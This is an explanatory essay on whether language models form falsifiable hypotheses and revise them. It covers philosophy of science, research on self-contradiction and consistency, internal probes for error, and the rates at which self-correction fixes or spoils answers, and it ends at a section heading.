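# Can current deep-learning systems form falsifiable hypotheses and revise them when their own outputs are contradicted?

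## What would count as forming a hypothesis and revising it?

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. Developers show a neural network very many examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network until its outputs fit them. The best-known results are language models, which are trained to predict text, and the chat programs built on them. Examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People now ask these systems to find faults in software, plan experiments and run simulations. Such work depends on proposing an explanation, testing it, and dropping it if the test contradicts it.

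Researchers disagree about whether current deep-learning systems form and revise hypotheses. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) concluded from more than 25,000 runs that they mostly do not. Three months later, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) described a system that, with the right software around it, goes through the whole cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and changed belief. The two papers use nearly the same labels for a system's steps, but they differ in the models they tested and in what surrounds the model. Seeing why either difference should matter requires a rough understanding of how these systems work.

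### Weights, context and harness

A network's weights are the numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in the network. During training, an algorithm changes the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Ordinary use after training does not change them.

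The network receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating this step hundreds of times to produce a whole answer. The sequence available to the network is its context, which consists of the user's question, any documents that came with it, and everything the model has written so far. A claim the model made three paragraphs ago can affect the next token only because it is still in the context. If the user asks again in a new conversation, the context no longer contains the claim, the weights haven't changed, and chance may lead to a different answer.

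Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that gets ground and then drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line, explaining that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the lines of the riddle and settled on the coffee bean. One riddle proves nothing in general, but the first response illustrates protecting a guess, and the second at least included alternatives.

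An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command, and software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then writes the next action. This software is called the harness, or in some papers the scaffold. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that improves itself, uses both terms for all the fixed parts of an agent other than the weights, including the standing instructions, the code that passes the model's requests to tools, and the code that extracts a final answer.

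Each new model has new weights and often runs in a new harness, so a finding applies only to the combination tested. Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and the open model GPT-OSS-120b, while Takahara and Mizoguchi mostly used the later GPT-5.5. A failure in the older models is a reason to repeat the experiment on newer ones, but it doesn't establish whether they fail too.

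### Popper's criterion and Duhem's objection

The usual standard for a good hypothesis is falsifiability, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He argued from the 1930s onwards that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would be incompatible with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* describes the logic as an asymmetry, in which no number of fitting cases can prove a claim like "All As are X", but a single genuine exception contradicts it.

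Popper often contrasted Einstein's theory with those of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which physicists of the day thought improbable, and Eddington's 1919 observations could have contradicted it. Popper thought Freud's and Adler's theories could accommodate any human behaviour, so no behaviour could count against them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later objected that Freud did name observations that would refute him, though he and Popper hardly disagreed about the standard of refutability. Popper also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", because otherwise a theorist can decide after an awkward result that it was never a real test.

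The difficulty is that a hypothesis hardly ever meets an observation alone. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, made the point at the start of the twentieth century. To get a prediction O out of a hypothesis H, one needs auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ about the instruments, the surroundings and much else:

(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) ⇒ O

If O then fails to appear, all that follows is

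¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ

When an experiment contradicts a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but we can't tell from the experiment which one. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this to knowledge in general. He described our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience contradicts the web, we can in principle repair it by revising almost any belief. In practice, he thought, people change as few beliefs as they can, and choose the ones that matter least to the rest.

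The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts the two standard cases of failed predictions from astronomy. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, they tried the same repair and proposed a hidden planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and general relativity later explained the anomaly. Astronomers could not tell from the failed predictions alone that the repair would work for Uranus but not for Mercury.

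A model that keeps its hypothesis after a failed prediction and blames the measurement has not necessarily gone wrong, since good scientists do it too. Popper came to accept that scientists may do this, but he rejected ad hoc changes, whose only purpose is to let the theory escape refutation. Proposing Neptune to save Newton's theory was acceptable because it predicted where the planet would be, and a telescope could have found nothing there. Imre Lakatos replied that if the telescope had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt rather than drop Newton's theory. He was probably right, so one refutation is seldom enough to decide whether a grand theory of physics is wrong. The hypotheses in experiments on language models are mostly much smaller, and researchers can often check their auxiliary assumptions one at a time.

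### Five steps

Between a first guess and a better one there are five things to get right, and researchers can test each of them separately:

1. State a claim that rules something out.
2. Derive a prediction from it.
3. Choose a test that could fail.
4. Register the conflict if the result goes against the prediction.
5. Change the claim, and not just its wording.

Suppose an online shop's program should give ten per cent off any order of 100 euros or more. An automatic test places an order of exactly 100 euros and checks that the bill is 90, but the program charges 100. A programmer or an agent has to find out why.

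"There is something wrong with the discount" is no use as a hypothesis, because nearly anything the program does next will fit it. "The code gives the discount above 100 euros, where the rule is 100 or more" is much better, since it rules out a full-price bill for an order of 101. *EvoBelief* (2026), a design for agents that keep a store of what they have learned, writes every hypothesis in a form that makes this explicit:

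H := (C ∧ A ⇒ Y)

When condition C holds, action A should produce the observable consequence Y. In the shop, C is an order above 100 euros, A is running the checkout, and Y is a ten per cent reduction. The second step is to calculate that an order of 101 euros should cost 90.90 euros.

For the third step, an order of 50 euros would be a poor choice, because it would be charged at full price whether the hypothesis or almost any rival were true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a stricter notion called severe testing. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. The 101-euro order comes close to meeting that standard. It is also a positive test, meaning that it tries a case that should fit the hypothesis. Psychologists have often treated a preference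 for positive tests as a bias since Peter Wason's rule-guessing experiment of 1960, but *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that such a test can refute a hypothesis that is broader than the truth.

Some studies stop before any result exists. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) gives a model a group of related papers and asks it for a gap in them, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could distinguish it from alternatives, the one deciding measurement, and results that would support and reject the hypothesis. This task applies Popper's demand for falsifiability. It tests the first three steps but doesn't show what the model would do if it received the rejecting result.

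In the shop example, the contradiction does arrive when the order of 101 euros costs 101. Registering the conflict means acknowledging that the prediction was 90.90 and that it failed. An agent can easily miss this step by printing the number and going on to its next command, or by describing the failure so gently that the description has no consequences. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) tests a set of Popperian instructions for models that write code. Under these instructions, when an answer fails a test, the model must not soften the failure by reporting that the answer "might benefit from refinement".

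The last step, revision, is the easiest to fake. "The comparison misbehaves under certain conditions" sounds like a revision, but it keeps the refuted idea and no longer rules out any result. "The discount code never runs" is a different claim, under which an order of 500 euros should cost 500 instead of the 450 predicted by the old hypothesis. Duhem's point applies here as well, since the hypothesis may have been right and the checkout may have run on an outdated copy of the program. That suspicion is reasonable if somebody then checks which copy ran. EvoBelief allows for such cases by keeping rival explanations side by side until later evidence separates them. How far confidence should shift between them in the meantime is a question for probability theory, particularly Bayes' rule.

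### Two kinds of conflict, three places to revise

The 101-euro bill is a conflict between an output and an observation, because the model predicted one result and the running program produced another. A model can also contradict itself, for example by stating in one answer that the shop's discount starts at 100 euros and in another that an order of 100 euros is charged full price. Anyone can find such a conflict by asking related questions and comparing the answers, without knowing anything about the shop. The comparison shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which. Finding no conflict doesn't show much either, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong throughout.

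A useful definition of belief for these cases is what a model asserts or acts on consistently across different ways of asking. This does not imply that the model is conscious. By this definition, a model that gives opposite answers to two phrasings of the same question has no belief to revise on that question.

The two kinds of conflict are more alike for a language model than for a person, because observations also reach the model as text. The program's output, the model's earlier prediction and a user's remark that "this is wrong" all appear in the same context. A sensible reader gives the program's output far more weight than the user's remark. A model that gives way to all of them equally will look responsive to evidence whenever the objection is correct, so an experiment needs to include some incorrect objections.

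A model can make a revision in three places. The most superficial is the answer, as when the model wrote "yes" and now writes "no". This can be a real correction, but it may leave the reason for the first answer unchanged, in which case the model repeats the mistake on the next related question.

The working hypothesis in the context lies deeper than that. It is the explanation from which the model derives its next predictions and actions. It is often scattered through a long chain of reasoning, where neither the model nor a human reader can easily trace what changed it. Takahara and Mizoguchi built a harness to make it explicit. The harness records each hypothesis in a register, with a probability that the agent assigns and a log from which nothing is deleted. Only evidence that passes a validation check can change the probability. The agent may mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8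 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. One entry started at 0.35, fell to 0.16 after a piece of evidence, and was marked as refuted. Such a record shows that a revision took place and which evidence prompted it, but not whether the agent interpreted the evidence correctly.

The third place is the weights, where revision requires further training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates an agent's weights (θ) from its scaffold (Σ) and from the temporary context of an interaction (X), and notes that a standard agent can adapt to a new situation by updating X while its underlying capabilities stay within the limits of its fixed set-up. So an agent may refute a hypothesis in one session, reason correctly from its replacement, and propose the refuted hypothesis again in the next session. A harness that saves notes and puts them back into the context can prevent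 this without changing the weights. Whether that counts as learning depends on the purpose. Saved notes may be enough for a week's laboratory project, but they don't remove a false belief from the weights, so it remains for every other user.

### What a failure or a success can mean

An agent that never gets past the first hypothesis about the shop may not know that a setting elsewhere can switch discounts off, or it may know this and fail to apply it. Asking it about the setting directly, in a fresh conversation, can often distinguish the two. Ríos-García and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. For each scientific domain, they wrote separate sets of questions for knowledge and for reasoning, and estimated each model's ability on both. In two domains, planning the synthesis of a molecule and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, two of their three models effectively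 lacked the required knowledge, so a poor score there is weak evidence about willingness to revise.

A model may succeed because it has already seen the answer in training. Any current model asked why Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's prediction will name general relativity. It has not tested and rejected the earlier hypothesis that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was responsible, because the textbooks in its training data already report that rejection. The same problem affects any benchmark whose questions appear in training data, which researchers call contamination.

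A test can reduce the role of recall by asking about something that nobody has written down. Takahara and Mizoguchi asked their agent which crystal structures are most stable for a family of compounds in one particular computer model of the forces between atoms, and why. General chemistry suggests possible explanations, but nobody knows how that model behaves until someone runs it. The agent could still rely on recall, since a familiar rule of chemistry might also hold in the model. Invented rules and unfamiliar games leave even less room for recall, but they are less like science.

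All this evidence comes from what a model writes and does, and a model can write "I was wrong" without changing how it computes its next answer. Some researchers therefore use a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They might record the activations for a few thousand true and false sentences, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations carry information that correlates with truth, at least for sentences like these, though the probe may have picked up something else that accompanies truth in the sample, such as familiar phrasing. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To find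 that out, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

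## Do language models contradict themselves, and is there an internal sign when they do?

Language models do contradict themselves, but how often depends heavily on the model and the kind of question. In tests from autumn 2026, the strongest models typically gave a claim and its negation probabilities that added up to one or very close to it. For some small open models, the sum was off by about 0.2 on average. The gap between the strongest models and the rest is clearer on harder questions, where a model first has to work out something that nobody has stated.

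To look for contradictions, researchers usually ask each related question in a fresh conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. What they measure is belief consistency, the agreement between answers to logically related questions. (This is different from "self-consistency" decoding, in which a model answers one question many times and the software takes the most common answer.)

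### Rewording, reversing and marking one's own work

A consistent model should at least give the same answer when someone rewords the question. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this with ParaRel, a collection they built of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth. They found poor consistency in all the models they tested, which were BERT and similar models that fill in a missing word.

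A model's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when rewording changes its answers to individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, got 38.3 per cent of about 1,040 factual questions right in their original wording and 37.4 per cent after rewording. The mismatch rate between wordings was 13.9 per cent, so gains and losses had mostly cancelled out. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains one model to write rewordings that lead another to answer wrongly, and applies a stricter rule under which a question fails if any of five rewordings produces a wrong answer. Larger models did better on a single rewording but still failed some questions under the five-rewording rule. Because the software picks tokens with some randomness, a careful study also needs to measure how much the answers vary for reasons other than meaning.

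Language models can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece, and then asked who composed the piece. The models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 per cent. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the context, so the problem was in how training had stored it in the weights.

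A model that can't answer the reversed question has failed to draw a consequence from something it can state, which isn't strictly a contradiction. The test also needs care because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse ("a dog is an animal" doesn't imply "an animal is a dog"). The usual remedy, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), is to train on both directions. That improves the answers, but in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little evidence that it gives a network a single fact it can use in both directions. Their probe results fit better with two separate entries, one for each direction.

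In the last kind of test, a model judges what it has just produced. In 2023 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues reported that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. GPT-4's judgements matched its answers in 76 per cent of cases. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ran this kind of test on ten models with 3,951 test instances, and found that agreement still varied between models and between tests. In one case a Gemini 2.5 model generated an example about the six-yard line in football and a list of its attributes, then judged that the example did not have all of them.

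### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model that defines a concept correctly can also recognise examples of it. Teachers usually assume that a pupil who can define a haiku can also recognise one. The paper argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

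To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S must be f*. A language model has "potemkin understanding" when

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The name refers to Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models did so correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The overall "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying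 and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

The 0.55 on classification means that the models got only a little over a quarter of the examples wrong, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing. Some of the concepts are also hard to apply, and the claim that people who could define them would not make such mistakes is supported by examples but not by scores from a comparison group.

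Their second measurement tests for contradiction more directly. A model produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and in a separate query had to decide which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. GPT-4o therefore disagreed with itself in about a third of cases, and o3-mini in fewer than two in a hundred. But how consistent a model looks depends on the test. In a third test, where models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini scored 0.66 on a similar scale.

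In one example from the third test, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then judged the answer incorrect. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats this kind of error in judging an answer separately from the failure to produce a correct fact.

### What a contradiction costs

Yes-or-no answers make contradictions easy to count, but they give no idea how bad each one is. For that, researchers ask for probabilities.

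Suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.6 and P(not A) = 0.5, and a bettor treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1.00 if the claim is true. The bettor buys both tickets for 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses 0.10 whether or not A is true. These bets form a Dutch book, which *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) defines as odds that guarantee the bookmaker a profit regardless of the facts. If the two probabilities added up to less than one, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the bettor instead.

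The simplest score is the distance from one, here |0.6 + 0.5 − 1| = 0.1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, preferred a score that takes more account of mistakes near certainty. They treat the two forecasts, p for A and q for not A, as prices in a market that rewards traders logarithmically. A trader corrects the prices to a consistent pair, p′ and 1 − p′. The trader's profit is

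- ln(p′/p) + ln(p′/(1 − q)) if A happens,
- ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − p′)/q) if it doesn't.

The largest profit the trader can guarantee comes from the p′ that makes the two lines equal, and it works out as

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For our model, p′ is about 0.55 and V is about 0.010. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but their V is about 0.057, more than five times as large. The larger value seems right, because moving a forecast from 1 per cent to 11 per cent changes the odds far more than moving it from 50 to 60 per cent.

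Coherence checks need some tolerance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) counted a pair of statements as exactly coherent only if four inequalities held to within a hundred-millionth, using probabilities estimated by a probe. Fewer than 0.21 per cent of pairs met this standard for any model in any domain. A standard that every model fails can't be used to rank them, so Paleka and colleagues chose V = 0.01 as the threshold for a failed check, which is roughly the value in our example.

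They applied ten checks of this kind to models from 2024, using questions about events after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of the pairs from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of those from news articles. It failed the paraphrase check about as often. These rates are high, but the model is now two years old.

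A model that gave a probability of 0.99 to the existence of the planet Vulcan and 0.01 to its non-existence would pass the negation check perfectly. Nobody could build a Dutch book against it, but it would lose money betting that Vulcan exists. A model that gives 0.5 to every claim also passes the negation and paraphrase checks, though its answers carry no information. Its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), is always 0.25.

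Still, consistency and accuracy often go together. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, failures on one check of conditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. The check for plain negation was not a reliable guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of any such correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

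### Measurements on the models of 2026

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested three small open models, each with about three to four billion weights, for use in simulations of public opinion. In these simulations, each person is represented by a language model that is given its own last probability and its neighbours' and outputs a new one. Imel and Qi rewrote each claim as its opposite and replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, which leaves the information unchanged. Each pair of answers should therefore have added up to 1, but Qwen3-4B's sums averaged 1.18. In a controlled set of 24 invented situations, all three models' discrepancies were two to ten times larger than those produced by a harmless rewording. Two simulated populations that started as mirror images diverged within five rounds.

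How much a model appears to contradict itself also depends on how its probabilities are obtained. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 480 pairs of questions, each asking whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should sum to one. When they were taken from Qwen3.8-27B's next-token probabilities, the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When the same model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average error fell to 0.122. In the sense of belief introduced earlier, the model had no belief on many of these questions. The error was 0.064 for Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. The paper also cites an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly.

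That last result suggests that negation alone has become too easy for the strongest models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tried something harder in October 2026. One of his items concerns a textile plant that may close. Three sources have reported on the closure, with conflicting reports, and each source is either careful or careless, which the model has to judge from a track record. The model answers separate questions about the chance of closure, the chance that a particular newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful or if it is careless. The answers should obey the law of total probability,

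P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

where z runs over the possibilities for the hidden fact. With the correct values for the plant, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model whose direct answer differs from the sum of its own parts is contradicting itself, whatever the truth about the plant. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. By asking some items in three wordings he could separate gaps that come and go with the wording from gaps that persist.

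| Model | Mean gap | Persistent part | Noise from rewording | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

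(The persistent part can exceed the mean gap because Potash calculates it differently, in a way that gives large gaps more weight.)

The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Every model's gap was close to zero on synthetic items that stated all the numbers, and probabilities that only had to add up to one nearly always did. The gaps were larger when a model had to weigh reports on several linked claims, especially when the prompt described the sources only in words such as "usually". In those cases, the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but averaging repeated answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency and leave much of Gemini's.

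Longer reasoning didn't make the models more consistent. The two most consistent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote nearly 17,000. When Potash compared wordings of the same question for one model, the wording that drew out more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less consistent. However, the developers' settings for reasoning effort are not comparable, and the main comparison uses 90 gaps per model, while the estimates of persistence use only 83. I trust the broad division between the top two and the bottom three more than any finer ranking.

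The last column may be the most useful. In every model, answers with a large gap had two to five times the error of consistent ones. This is partly arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the right one. But somebody who doesn't know the right answer can still use the gap to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. It is less clear which number to distrust, because on inconsistent items Gemini's direct answer was usually worse than the sum of the parts, while the reverse was true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

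### Repairing contradictions from outside

If software can detect a contradiction, it can also try to remove it. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, does this for simple facts about animals and plants. It adds a memory and a constraint solver to a language model without changing the model's weights.

The procedure is easiest to follow with an invented case. The software first collects the model's answers and its confidence in each:

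- A whale is a mammal: yes, 0.8.
- A whale is a fish: yes, 0.9.
- A whale has gills: yes, 0.7.

It then compares the answers with three rules: fish have gills, no mammal is a fish, and no mammal has gills. The three answers break the last two. Finally, the solver flips the set of answers that gives the lowest total penalty. Flipping an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty that we can take to be very high. Flipping "mammal" satisfies every rule with a penalty of 0.8. Flipping both "fish" and "gills" also satisfies every rule, but with a penalty of 1.6. So the solver's output is that a whale is a fish with gills and not a mammal.

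I chose the numbers in this example to make the method fail. If the model had been less confident in its two wrong answers, the solver would have kept the right one, and Kassner and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy as well as consistency on the facts they tested. It works when a model's mistakes are scattered among many correct answers but fails when the mistakes support one another. BeliefBank also adds relevant stored answers to the context for new questions, so that the model can answer differently.

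BeliefBank relies on rules that people have to write. ConCoRD, by Eric Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, replaces them with a second model trained to predict whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The first model generates several candidate answers to each question, the second scores how well pairs of candidates fit together, and a solver picks the combination with the best total of confidence and fit. This extends the method to subjects without written rules, but the second model can also make mistakes.

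When a model gives probabilities, a contradiction can be repaired by adjusting them rather than flipping an answer. For the model that gave 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not A, Imel and Qi's method averages 0.6 with 1 − 0.5, which gives 0.55 for A and 0.45 for not A. If the two original forecasts differ by δ when both are expressed as probabilities of A, the average Brier score falls by δ²/4, here 0.0025, whether or not A is true. This improvement is guaranteed only for a single step. When Imel and Qi fed the repaired numbers back into their simulations, the final result beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

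Paleka and colleagues got similarly disappointing results from a forecaster they built, which asks itself related questions and then adopts the corrected prices from the betting calculation. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Repairing answers outside the model can make them agree, but it adds no information about the world beyond what the answers and the rules already contain. Training a model to be coherent is a different approach because it changes the weights.

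### Signs of error inside the network

The repair would work better if the solver had an estimate of how reliable each answer is. A model's stated confidence is one such estimate, and its internal activations may provide a better one.

Most of this research looks for signs of error rather than contradiction, and the two may look different inside a network. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that ordinary false statements and statements that could not be true correspond to different directions in a model's representation, so a probe for one may miss the other.

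In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used negation consistency to look for an internal sign of truth. They searched a model's activations for a direction that gave a statement and its negation values adding up to one, without using labels for which statements were true. Giving every statement a value of 0.5 would meet that condition, so they also penalized values near 0.5. The method often separated true statements from false ones. But in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many features unrelated to truth meet the same conditions, so the search may find one of those instead.

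A more direct method is to train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues did this with versions of Mistral and Llama that had seven or eight billion weights. They recorded activations at different points in each response and found the strongest signal at the words that give the answer, such as "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France. Earlier probes often used the last token of the response, where the signal is weaker.

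Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset often did badly on another unless the two required similar skills, so there seems to be no single all-purpose error signal, at least in those models. They also had the models answer the same question many times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Sometimes it picked the correct answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one. The paper's title, "LLMs Know More Than They Show", is based on this result, though "know" is a strong word for information that a separately trained classifier can extract.

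*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) applies the same idea to chains of reasoning, in which a model often reaches an answer, doubts it and carries on. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations at these intermediate answers to predict whether each was correct. The probe's confidence closely matched how often the answers were correct. Stopping the reasoning once the probe predicted a correct answer saved about a quarter of the tokens without loss of accuracy.

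Without the probe, the models kept rechecking answers that were already right, so they made poor use of the information they contained. The saving shows that an outside program can usefully act on the signal, but it is weak evidence about what the network itself does with it.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe trained to detect a model's errors may have learned to detect difficult questions instead. Models get hard questions wrong more often, and those questions may leave a recognisable trace in the activations, so such a probe would predict errors quite well. Testing it on questions that are all equally difficult might reveal this problem, but testing it on new questions of the same sort as before won't.

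Even when the activations contain the right answer, the network may compute it too late. *The Validation Gap* (2025) shows how this can happen in small models with simple sums. The models had to say whether a worked solution was valid. They had trouble spotting errors that were repeated in the final answer, as when a solution says "5 + 8 = 16" and then gives 16 as its answer. Yet when the models had to complete the equations themselves, they got every one right.

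The researchers found that the check takes place mainly in the network's middle layers and relies on components that compare numbers in the text. The model detects the error if the equation gives 16 and the final answer is 13, but accepts the solution if both are 16. It fully computes the correct sum, 13, only in later layers, after the check. A probe on those later layers could read the correct answer even while the model accepted the wrong one.

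They then tested this explanation by passing information from later layers back to earlier ones. This made the computed sum available in time, and the models then detected many more of the errors that appeared in both places.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to mark its own attempts as successes or failures. Switching off as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, could stop it from verifying its answers, so the network does use the signal in this model. Checking is unusually easy in this game because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. However, Lee and colleagues found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model,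 and other researchers have looked for a direction in activation space that controls correction more broadly.

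## Can a model correct its own answer when nobody says it is wrong?

When a model reviews its own work, it can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. On review it fixes 3 of the 20 wrong answers (15 per cent) and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones (5 per cent). It now has 79 right. In general, if a is the accuracy before revision, b the share of right answers spoiled and c the share of wrong answers fixed, the accuracy afterwards is

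a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Revision pays only when c/b exceeds a/(1 − a). That threshold is 4 in this example, and the model managed 3.

The condition gets harder to meet as models become more accurate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports on a DeepSeek model that answered 94 per cent of questions correctly and fixed 16.7 per cent of its errors on review. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if the model changes more than about 1.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Two weaker models fixed a larger share of their errors, 26.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29.1 per cent for a Claude model. Yet the Claude model had detected only 10.1 per cent of its errors, compared with 81.5 per cent for GPT-3.5. A model can apparently replace a wrong answer without detecting that it was wrong, perhaps by solving the problem afresh. Such a second attempt is useful, but it is not a revision made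 in response to a detected conflict. A high correction rate may also reflect forced changes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about methods that correct often but still score poorly.

More rounds of review don't necessarily raise accuracy. If b and c stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards c/(b + c), which is 0.75 in the first example. A model that starts at 0.80 drops to 0.79 and then to 0.782, while one that starts at 0.60 rises towards 0.75. The same rates can therefore raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses these two rates to compare ways of revising. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives that if the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − a), which approaches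 1. Real models probably do worse than this, because the errors left after a few rounds tend to be harder to correct.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

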